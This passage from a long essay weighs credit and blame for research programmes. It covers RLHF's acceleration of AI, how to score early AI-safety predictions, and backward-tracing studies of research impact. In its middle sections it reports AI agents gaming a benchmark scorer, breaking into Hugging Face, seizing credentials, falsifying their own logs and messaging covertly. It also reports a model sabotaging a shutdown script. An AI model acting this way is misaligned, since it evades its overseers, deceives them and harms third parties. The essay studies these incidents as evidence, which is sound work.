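Christiano had a further objection, that if everybody credited with the AI boom received as much as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would come to far more than the boom. This is less damaging than it sounds. If a company needed both of its founders, each of them made the whole difference, and their contributions add up to twice the company. (With the two teams that proved Parisi's conjecture on the same day, it was the other way round, and each contribution came to zero.) Christiano himself later supplied a defence of Habryka's number. If a hundred independent influences each move investment up or down by $10 billion, many of them cancel out, and the typical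 total swing is

√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

So $10 billion for one very successful product is not absurd.

### When the contribution may be a harm

A defender of knot tables or logic programming wants the contribution to be as large as possible, but RLHF's contribution earns both praise from people who value useful AI and blame from people who fear a race to build it. Ouyang and colleagues could point to real improvements. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that most accelerated AI. He isn't confident that this acceleration was bad for the world, but he objects that people who said they wanted to put safety ahead of capability did the opposite and found reasons why it didn't count.

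Habryka had made a similar complaint in 2023, saying that some researchers told him their work on RLHF was important because nobody else was likely to do it, while also denying that it would speed up AI very much. A commenter on Ngo's post called such reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud", because it means crediting the work with its good effects while treating the bad ones as inevitable. Anyone who claims that RLHF came three years early because of Christiano has to count three years of both its good and bad effects.

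Christiano's reply avoids the inconsistency. He says he always thought somebody would develop RLHF, and that doing it early was meant to let researchers reach the harder problems sooner. In the early years no product depended on it, so safety researchers got a head start with little downside. By the time it mattered commercially, others would have developed it anyway. This position is coherent, but a head start is useful only if people use it. Amplification and debate didn't work on the models of the time, and Christiano regards this as the most compelling argument against his impact. Researchers could have worked on other things and waited for someone else to develop RLHF. The head start did give them some earlier experience of how RLHF goes wrong, which is useful, but much less than he had hoped for.

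His other defence concerns what people in the field call an overhang. He argues that if researchers had held RLHF back, the public would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once people found out. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that one can defend speeding up almost anything this way, by assuming that something else will slow progress later. The argument is also nearly impossible to refute, because one can always imagine a worse world than the actual one. More generally, Ngo warns that the past could have gone in so many ways that people with a stake in the answer will settle on the version that suits them.

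The warning also applies to critics. Ngo's mistake about the InstructGPT comparison and his certainty about Sydney both happen to favour his own argument. One safeguard is to estimate when the substitute would have arrived before asking whether the early arrival was good or bad, and to use the same estimate for the benefits and the harms.

The decision to start the work in 2017 looks sound. Most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and showing otherwise took few resources. Language models were so weak that one early attempt to apply the method to them didn't look worth scaling up. The case for helping to turn RLHF into a product a few years later is weaker. By about 2021 Habryka was arguing with people in the field that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, so those who carried on could have seen the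 risk even if they judged it to be small.

### Credit for holding back

If some contributions are harmful, people who decide not to make them deserve some credit, but they rarely get it. Jan, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described such a case under Ngo's post. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how to make language models more capable, for instance by letting them write down intermediate steps. The group decided not to publish these ideas and worked on other things, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. Jan wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and he thought a version of the group that had pursued the ideas would probably have become richer and more famous.

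His story is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it, since, as another commenter pointed out, anyone can claim not to have done something. Someone suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of a dangerous idea and reveal the text once others had found it. That would prove they had the idea by that date, but not that it would have worked, and having an idea is usually a small part of making it work. The restraint may also have changed little, because other people were soon giving models room to reason in steps. By the standard that reduces Christiano's blame, the Prague group also deserves little credit.

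Ngo concluded that "alignment research" is no longer worth promoting as a field, and that people should aim for deep scientific understanding instead. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that the two had extremely different ideas of how to build a scientific foundation, and objected to restricting which questions researchers may ask. Ngo answered that he wanted no such restriction, only more curiosity about why things work. The Anthropic researcher agreed that it matters whether things have gone well so far through luck or because safety work helped, and was willing to reconsider working in the field if Ngo could make a detailed enough case. Another commenter wanted somebody to estimate the harm from speeding up the race "using numbers instead of just vibes". The rough estimates that Christiano and Habryka exchanged in 2023 are still among the few attempts to do this.

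## Early warnings about AI that are said to have come true

Some defenders of early AI safety research point to its predictions rather than to its attempted solutions, such as iterated amplification and agent foundations. In December 2025, the employee who had praised the agent foundations team also wrote, in the discussion under MIRI's fundraising appeal, that MIRI's core predictions about how machines would go wrong at today's level were "being borne out". His examples were emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies. Brittle proxies are measures of success that stop tracking what people want once a system tries hard to score well on them.

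Clara Collier came to a very different conclusion in Asterisk magazine, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She writes that the systems Yudkowsky described around 2008 were hand-coded and today's are neural networks trained on data, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". Both could be partly right, because the early researchers predicted several things.

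### How to score an old prediction

Scoring an old forecast has to start from its original text and date, because hindsight bias distorts what people, including critics, remember of it. One critic in the MIRI discussion claimed that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI over deep learning in about 2015, then found the old Facebook comments and admitted misremembering important details.

The text must also be specific enough to rule something out. "AI may behave in unexpected ways" can't fail, so it earns nothing when AI does. And the outcome must be likelier on the author's view than on a rival's, which a ratio can measure:

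probability of the outcome on the author's view / its probability on the rival view.

A reader multiplies their previous odds between the two views by this ratio. If both sides would have called the outcome 90% likely, the ratio is 1 and the author's correct prediction leaves the odds unchanged.

In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded their forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores, a result at least 16 / 8 = 2 times as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. If no AI had managed it, that outcome would have been about 92 / 84 ≈ 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's. The result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had also thought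 it unlikely.

Misses belong in the same calculation. Someone who quotes only the forecasts that came true has in effect deleted every ratio below 1.

### Systems that exploit their reward

The text usually cited for the first prediction is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which described five practical problems that might cause accidents with AI. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a solution to the designer's objective that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess "might disable its vision so that it won't find any messes", or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones.

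The paper describes a specific mechanism but says only that it might occur, without giving a date or a frequency. The problem was also already familiar in 2016. In 1998 two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards a goal. They forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Hardly anyone in 2016 would have denied that future systems would sometimes do such things, so the ratio for that part of the prediction is close to 1.

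Amodei and colleagues made a riskier prediction, that the need to deal with such problems would grow. They expected systems to learn more by trial and error, in more complex surroundings and with more autonomy, and noted that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. One could reasonably have expected the opposite, since a smarter system better understands what people want and developers can fix the flaws they notice.

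So far the evidence favours the paper. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, mentions in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that a review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating. METR later documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

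### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by using one specific weakness. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

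In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the exchange and 700 that joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

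Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. From reading about the benchmark, they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how this scorer worked. The Decoder reported in July that they were looking for the answers, and Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the same.

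Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions. Another AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the exact figures are uncertain.

This case strongly supports the warning about reward hacking. The agents prioritised a passing score over doing the task, and put enormous effort into getting one. They missed an easier way, because OpenAI hadn't switched on the check they expected and they could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

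It is weaker evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. On the forum LessWrong, where the investigators also posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader pointed out that impossible tasks are a well-known way to provoke cheating, and estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym are impossible. The agents had also been told to hack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company did not mean to release.

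The MIRI employee's list included deception, for which the incident provides mixed evidence. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful tests of this. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and according to a separate summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, the same techniques could have misled a human reader, and they altered parts of the records that the investigators were reading.

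### Resources and shutdown

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a bolder prediction eight years before *Concrete Problems*. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he imagined a robot built to play chess and warned, "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off", because it could not play chess while off. He also expected it to seek more computers and energy, since these help with almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he added that the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

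In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls listeners standing up red in the face to object to his prediction about AI drives. Because people disputed it, the prediction would deserve more credit if it came true than the one about reward hacking. But he defined the drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". A robot that lets people switch it off therefore doesn't refute him, since somebody may have taken precautions.

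The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents fits well with what Omohundro wrote about resources 18 years earlier, when no AI system could do anything of the kind. The agents broke into other machines, and 66 of the 100 in the sample sought shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any later plan.

They fit Omohundro's prediction about self-protection badly. Some agents agreed to end their own runs, or to risk crashing them, so that others could learn about the scorer. One that thought it had already spoiled its chances reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A defender of Omohundro can reply that staying switched on was only a means to an end, so an agent with nothing left to win has no reason to keep running. That is fair, but it makes the prediction depend on what the agent wants, and nobody had predicted that agents would want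 to help strangers with different tasks. Cotra lists this altruism among the things she got wrong beforehand.

The incident also did not test resistance to being switched off. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think something outside probably shut them down without warning. In a better test, reported in 2025 by the nonprofit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. This looks more like confusion about which order to follow than a drive to survive, though the need for such explicit instructions is still a concern.

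Omohundro also made one prediction that clearly failed. In his paper's abstract, which he put online in November 2007, he expected almost all systems to protect "their utility measurement systems from corruption", but the agents of 2026 spent days trying to corrupt theirs. In his talk, he allowed for one case in which this could happen, where a chess robot told to increase a counter of games won could just change the counter. He said a robot whose goal is to win real games would have no reason to do so. But he treated this as a matter of how the designer writes the goal. Nobody writes down the goals of a neural network, and training on scores may well produce systems that pursue the scores themselves. *Concrete Problems* was a better guide on this point.

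Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested a limit to the theory. An AI that isn't confident of winning a conflict with people has less reason to start one and more reason to cooperate. The obedience of today's systems is therefore little evidence about the behaviour of much stronger ones. This point is sensible, and Shulman made it before today's systems existed, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But it also means that present evidence can hardly test the most frightening version of the prediction.

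### Sudden or gradual progress

In December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a local jump in the ability of some AI system, "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson expected many organisations to advance together and borrow from one another. In 2018, Christiano took a position similar to Hanson's and offered a way to test it. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

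Events since then fit Hanson's and Christiano's views better. AI improved over several years and many releases, several companies kept pace with one another, and the public could watch. But Yudkowsky was describing what would follow once an AI could improve itself without much help, so his supporters can say that this hasn't happened yet. Christiano's test is also still undecided, because the world economy would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and it grows about 3%.

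Everyone in this debate has been wrong about something. Hanson thought that computer copies of human brains would probably come before any other kind of general AI, and there is no sign of them. Christiano underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, as the Olympiad results showed. Even steady progress in ability can produce sudden changes in behaviour. Cotra writes that six months before the attack, a typical known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

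### Which technology would get there

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that symbolic AI systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon", though critics sometimes claim he bet on that approach. He didn't expect much from neural networks either. Collier notes that most researchers of the time shared this view and that Yudkowsky has since admitted the mistake. MIRI's old plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI also made sense only if clever ideas mattered far more than computing power, an assumption that now looks badly wrong.

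The roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made better forecasts. Moravec argued for decades that AI would follow the growth of computing power, and in about 2008 Legg was already giving dates around 2028 for human-level AI. Their reasons have held up as well as their dates. But it wasn't obvious then how to tell them from the dozens of equally confident forecasters who were wrong, so it doesn't follow that everyone should have listened to them.

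The MIRI employee answers that the technology was never decisive. He compares the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. Omohundro's talk gives this some support, because he said in 2008, before deep learning became dominant, that his argument covered neural networks, theorem provers and everything else at the conference.

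People are sure the chess engine Stockfish will win because they have seen it win thousands of games, but nobody has seen a superintelligence in action. The argument that any determined goal-seeker will seek resources doesn't depend on a particular technology. How likely training is to produce such a goal-seeker, and with which goals, does depend on the technology, and Collier's criticism is strongest on this point. She suggests that systems trained on human writing may absorb human values. MIRI replies that trained systems are harder to make safe than hand-coded ones because nobody understands how they work internally. But if MIRI considered hand-coded AI deadly and considers trained AI worse, it is unclear what kind of AI would have reassured it.

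Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasts, has argued that one of MIRI's early predictions was wrong. He says MIRI expected it to be very hard to get human values into a machine at all, but language models turned out to handle them rather well. MIRI's defenders answer that MIRI only ever doubted whether an AI would care about those values. The prediction, made some twenty years ago, was unspecific enough that MIRI's texts from the time have passages that fit both readings.

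Another participant in the fundraiser discussion objected that the predictions now coming true are that AI is hard to control, whereas MIRI's book claims that superintelligence would kill everyone. Reward hacking is again only weak evidence for the second claim, because most people who reject that claim also expected reward hacking.

The early researchers deserve the most credit for a broader prediction, that AI might become one of the most important technologies in the world within a few decades. Most experts at the time ignored the idea or laughed at it.

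### Whether the warnings changed anything

A correct warning counts as a contribution only if somebody acted on it, so the early researchers' defenders also have to show that the warnings changed what developers built, measured or prepared for.

*Concrete Problems* arguably passes the first two tests. A year after it appeared, two of its authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped to make RLHF work with deep neural networks, which spared designers from writing the reward by hand. Later in 2017, other researchers built small test worlds to measure how agents handle problems of this kind, and credited the paper for one of them. The substitute test is harder to pass, because reward hacking ruins products and companies would have had to study it anyway, probably within a few years.

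The warnings seem to have helped least with preparation. On 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal software store and were using it to leave one another messages. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness, wiped the store and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were passing messages through the store again. OpenAI still ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark with impossible tasks, despite having a ten-year-old paper on agents that game their objectives and a recent example in its own systems.

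OpenAI couldn't have learned from general warnings which piece of software would leak. A LessWrong curator, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought people had predicted this sort of behaviour long ago, but only "in the macro". That broad prediction still justified assuming that the agents would look for a way round the rules.

The investigation that followed reflects better on the people who gave the warnings. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, a precaution many safety researchers have urged because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. The agents that tampered with records of their actions seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning, which let Wijk and colleagues see what they were trying to do. Both organisations behind the investigation, METR and Redwood Research,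 also grew out of the community that had been issuing the warnings. Without that community, fewer outsiders would probably have had the skills to do the work.

Warnings can also lead developers to act in ways that the people who gave the warnings regret. Several people who took the danger of AI seriously responded by founding companies to build it more safely, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and this may have sped up the technology more than any safety paper slowed it down.

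Cotra has since issued a warning of her own that will be easier to score. At the end of August 2026 she wrote that within six months, leading agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. The deadline is the end of February 2027, and most people would have put the chance much lower. The word "capable" makes the prediction harder to check, because it could be right even if no agent tries. AI companies could settle it by testing for that ability before the deadline, and the warning would then have had an effect whatever the result.

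## How studies trace later results back to earlier research

Each of these cases depends on someone's reconstruction of how a later result came about. Since the 1960s, funders have paid for such reconstructions on a larger scale, usually to learn what kind of research is worth supporting. Three American studies from the 1960s and 1970s estimated how much research without a practical aim had contributed to practical advances. The estimates ranged from less than 1% to about 70%.

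All three studies used backward tracing, which starts from a success and lists the earlier work that led to it. This requires deciding what counts as a step and how far back to look, and those decisions largely determined the answers.

### Three studies and their answers

The US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight in 1965. Teams made up mostly of its own scientists and engineers examined weapons and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, for knowledge that the designers of earlier systems had not used. They then searched for the "events" behind each improvement, meaning fairly short pieces of work in which somebody had a new idea and showed that it was feasible. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) classes 91% of the events as research in technology and 9% as science, most of which was directed at a specific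 problem.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research without a practical mission, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study covered the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic materials for computer memories, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas.

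Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, feared that the government would apply the lessons of missile development to medicine. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1966 that the time had come "to zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to choose the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, examined about 4,000 articles, and picked out those they considered essential to the advances. They published their results in *Science* in 1976.

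| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes traced | 20 military systems | 5 innovations | 10 medical advances |
| Steps counted | 710 events | 341 events | 529 key articles |
| Window | 1945 to about 1963 | From the 1850s | No fixed start |
| Share from research without a practical aim | About 0.3% | About 70% | 41% |

Comroe and Dripps are better known for a higher figure, 62%, which is the share they classed as basic research.

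### How the choices decided the answers

Hindsight's teams studied a period of 19 years, which was too short to capture most of what undirected science could have contributed. They found that basic research directed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

An invented example shows how much the start date can change the result. Suppose a missile from 1963 depends on ten steps. Four are undirected science from 1865, 1905, 1927 and 1940, and six are engineering from 1948 to 1961. Undirected science makes up none of the six steps counted from 1945, but four of the ten counted from 1850.

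In their 1967 *Science* article *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10% of the innovations behind the newer systems had existed when engineers designed the earlier ones. But the comparison with older equipment narrowed the count further by excluding anything that both generations of a weapon used, however much the weapon depended on it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events. It also accepted that Hindsight supported no valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research.

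A longer window isn't always better. Every missile depends on Newton's laws, so tracing one back to them doesn't help anyone choose between two proposals today. The further back a study goes, the more time other people would have had to make the same discovery. The three studies applied only the path test and didn't estimate what would have happened without a given step.

The studies also gave each event equal weight. In Hindsight's total, an event that helped create the transistor counts as much as one that improved a single component of a naval mine.

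Each study reached a conclusion that suited the people behind it. Hindsight was partly a response to suggestions that Congress could cut the defence research budget because other agencies' research could meet military needs. Its teams concluded that the Defense Department had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, although the department had spent $10 billion on research in those years and industry and other agencies had spent about $7 billion. The findings of TRACES favoured the kind of research that the NSF funds, and those of Comroe and Dripps favoured the kind that many of their colleagues did.

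The choice of successes was enough to produce these results, without any cheating. Scientists are the main users of matrix isolation and electron microscopes, so tracing the origins of these tools predictably led to other scientists.

A laboratory could also lose credit for its work because nobody had kept the records. The team that studied Minuteman II found that companies were happy to report their contributions because they hoped for further business. Government laboratories had often lost the relevant staff, and had less time, poorer records and less reason to help.

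Hindsight's method was fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and the larger sample included about 90% of the events in the smaller one. But both teams used the same window, so their agreement doesn't show whether it was the right one.

### The attempt to repeat Comroe and Dripps

Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the 1976 study unscientific and asked for larger, better studies. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their physicians or counted the votes. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that people widely took the 1976 study as a justification for funding laboratory research.

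Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They polled doctors, nurses and others, who ranked mechanical ventilation as the most important advance. Steroids given to mothers before a premature birth came third, possibly because an office error had put them on the questionnaire twice.

Grant and colleagues could not complete the next step. Comroe and Dripps had listed the "essential bodies of knowledge" behind each advance, but Grant and colleagues could find no workable rule for what was essential. A strict rule gave the same bland path every time, from discovery through animal experiments to trials in people. A looser rule had no natural limit. For example, doctors had known about the steroids for some time but adopted them widely only after statisticians had combined the results of several trials. The statistical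 method was therefore essential too, and so, presumably, was the work it was based on. They also could not find a repeatable way to decide which papers were "key".

Later researchers concluded that nobody could repeat Comroe and Dripps's study as described, so they traced citations instead. They took papers on five advances from 1995 to 1999, collected the works those papers cited most, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, far below the 62% that Comroe and Dripps had reported.

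This doesn't show that the true figure is 21% or less. They classified papers by journal, and more than a third appeared in journals without a classification. The 21% comes from the oldest papers on artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing. Of those 215 papers, 45 were in basic journals and 99 in unclassified ones. Leaving out the unclassified papers gives

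45 / (215 − 99) ≈ 39%.

How far back researchers trace also affects how much basic research they find. Basic journals published 8% of the newest surfactant papers and 21% of the oldest, and most of the oldest were only about 20 years old.

The two studies also meant different things by "basic". For Comroe and Dripps it was any research into the mechanism behind an effect, including the mechanism of a disease. By that definition 62% of the key research was basic, made up of 37% that had no clinical aim and 25% that had one. Only the 37% fits the picture of scientists following their curiosity, which is probably what a politician who hears the 62% figure will imagine.

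### The failures that backward tracing never sees

Comroe and Dripps counted an article as "key" only if it had helped bring about one of the ten advances. That rule is reasonable for a history of those advances, but it excludes every promising paper that led nowhere, so this kind of tracing cannot show how often failed research leads to later advances.

Suppose a team traces 20 successful devices and finds that 5 of them each drew something important from a different abandoned programme. The team would report the same findings whether funders had abandoned 10 programmes in that period or 500, even though half of the programmes would have contributed to a successful device in the first case and only 1% in the second.

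The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted that it had studied only successes and had no control group. It still assumed that management styles rarely found among its successes must have failed more often, though those styles may simply have been rare. It also called the Navaho, a missile that never entered service, a prolific source of useful technology. That claim is reasonable, since engineers adapted the Navaho's rocket engines for later missiles. But people remember the Navaho because its technology was used in successful weapons, and nobody listed the cancelled missiles that contributed nothing to later weapons.

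### Following research forwards

Forward tracing starts with a full set of funded projects and records what became of each. Grant and colleagues published their work alongside a companion study that used this method, and Jonathan Grant continued using it at the research institute RAND Europe.

The largest example is a 2017 study by the economists Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, which linked patents to 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic and applied grants did about equally well. Because the data also include grants with no link to a patent, these figures are success rates, which none of the backward studies could provide.

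RAND Europe's Retrosight studies cover far fewer projects in much more detail. For the 2011 study of heart disease and stroke research, the team chose 29 grants from Australia, Canada and Britain that were then 15 to 20 years old. They interviewed the researchers, checked documents and publications, and scored each project for its effects on knowledge, later research, policy, health and the economy. A minority of the projects accounted for most of the impact. Clinical research had more effect outside universities than basic research, which had more influence on other academics. A later study of 18 mental health projects also found that clinical research had done more for patients.

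Studies that trace research forward also have a cutoff, but it comes at the end of the period studied rather than the start. If basic research often takes more than 20 years to reach patients, a study that stops after 20 years will underrate it, much as Hindsight did. Patents are also a poor measure of success for projects in pure mathematics or public health.

In 2025, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy estimated how a smaller NIH budget might have affected drug development. They used the scores reviewers gave at the time to identify the grants that would not have been funded if the budget had been 40% smaller, then looked at 557 drugs approved since 2000. More than half had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. But a patent can cite dozens of papers, and losing one of them might not have stopped the drug. Only a few per cent of the drugs had a patent that acknowledged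 money from one of the grants. The share of drugs that depended on the grants probably lies somewhere in the wide range between these two figures.

None of these studies measures how often failed projects lead to useful results, because they don't record whether each project achieved its own aim. A project that failed but left a useful by-product looks the same in the data as one that did what it set out to do. To measure that rate, researchers would have to compare a full set of projects with their original proposals and then follow the ones that failed. For the American cancer virus programme, that would mean starting with all 131 contracts of 1972 instead of with the cancer gene in chickens.

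### Which evidence counts for most

Evidence about a single programme varies greatly in strength. A rough ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

| Evidence | Test it informs |
|---|---|
| Natural experiments in funding | Substitute, cost |
| Proposals, notebooks and letters from the time | Aim, path |
| Near-simultaneous discovery | Substitute |
| Citations of work that the later result uses | Path |
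| Career paths | Path |
| Recognition of an old paper after decades | Path |
| Funding acknowledgements | Path, for the money only |
| Ceremonial citations | None |

The selection test needs something else, a complete list of comparable programmes.

Natural experiments come first because they include a comparison group. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists whose NIH applications scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. The two groups were about equally good, so later differences between them were mostly due to the money. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%, probably because many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. A funder that counted every paper by its grant-holders as its own contribution would greatly overstate its effect.

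The result holds for applications near the cut-off, and the best proposals may depend more on their grants. Papers are also only one kind of output. Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) used quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by companies. Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) found that when university researchers lost federal money, they published less and started fewer high-tech companies but patented more, so counting only patents would make the cuts look helpful.

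Natural experiments are rarely available for a single programme. MIRI received one sequence of grants, and there is no comparable institute that narrowly missed them. In such cases, documents from the time are usually the best evidence. Tait remarked in his first major paper on knots that Thomson's atoms had led him to the subject. This is stronger evidence than later tributes because he did not yet have a reputation as a founder of knot theory to protect.

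Later work often cites research it doesn't depend on. In 1975 the physicist Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 physics papers and judged about 40% of the references perfunctory. Counting citations by computer can't separate these from the rest, so somebody has to read the sentence around each reference and check whether a proof, method or measurement depends on it. Patents have a similar problem, since lawyers and examiners may add references that the inventors never used.

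Gregor Mendel's work on peas shows why late recognition is weaker evidence than it seems. He published it in 1866, and hardly anyone took notice until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months of one another. All three cited Mendel, so citations connect their work to his, but each said he had found the pattern before reading Mendel's paper. Historians doubt parts of their stories, but if even one of them is true, genetics would have started at about the same time without Mendel. The world gained very little from his finding the pattern 34 years earlier, because almost nobody read his paper in that time.

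Simultaneous discovery can also make a research programme look less necessary than it was. Temin and Baltimore found reverse transcriptase independently, so the discovery didn't require both of them. But both had learned from tumour virology, so their simultaneous discovery is no evidence that the enzyme would have been found without that field. Before citing a simultaneous discovery as evidence that a programme was unnecessary, researchers have to check that the second discoverer owed nothing to it.

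There is no comparison group for the Fifth Generation's engineers, but there is one for NIH applicants. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) followed young scientists who had narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. Those who missed were more likely to drop out, but those who stayed later wrote highly cited papers at a higher rate than the winners. A list of a programme's successful alumni is therefore weak evidence of what the programme did for them.

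### Why memories are not enough

Much of the evidence in these studies comes from interviews. Hindsight's teams accepted some claims to an invention without a patent or other document if the inventor's colleagues and managers agreed. That was good enough for studying how laboratories worked, but hindsight bias makes it inadequate for deciding whose work led to a later result.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the events described. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British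 had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. The students had all read the same account, so only the supposed ending can explain the difference. In further experiments, he asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but it still influenced their answers.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same effect in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various results. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A founder who says "we always expected this" may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

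Written forecasts are the best protection against hindsight bias, because nobody has to remember them. For decisions that left no forecast, it helps to consider how things could have turned out differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history and the supposed diagnosis, and found less hindsight bias among those who first had to write down a reason for each alternative diagnosis. Two or three serious alternatives are enough, and asking for too many can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten ways an event could have gone differently made the bias worse. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

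### A file to start keeping now

A programme that might one day want to claim a legacy can collect most of the evidence cheaply while it is running. A useful file would contain:

- The aims, with a date for each and a description of what would count as missing it. If the aims change, the old version stays in the file.
- The staff's probabilities for success and for two or three other outcomes, including any by-products they expect.
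- The names of other groups that might get the same results, and an estimate of how long they would take.
- A log of who used what. A short message from an outsider explaining which theorem or piece of code they needed, and what they would have done without it, is better than a hundred citations.
- Every project the programme started, including those it dropped, with the cost in money and staff time and any harm.
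- The people who nearly joined, such as the runners-up for jobs and fellowships, so that somebody can later compare their careers with those of the people who did.

The programme should deposit a dated copy of its file with an outsider every year, because a file that its own staff can edit is not much more reliable than their memories.

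## Whether a later benefit can justify the original decision

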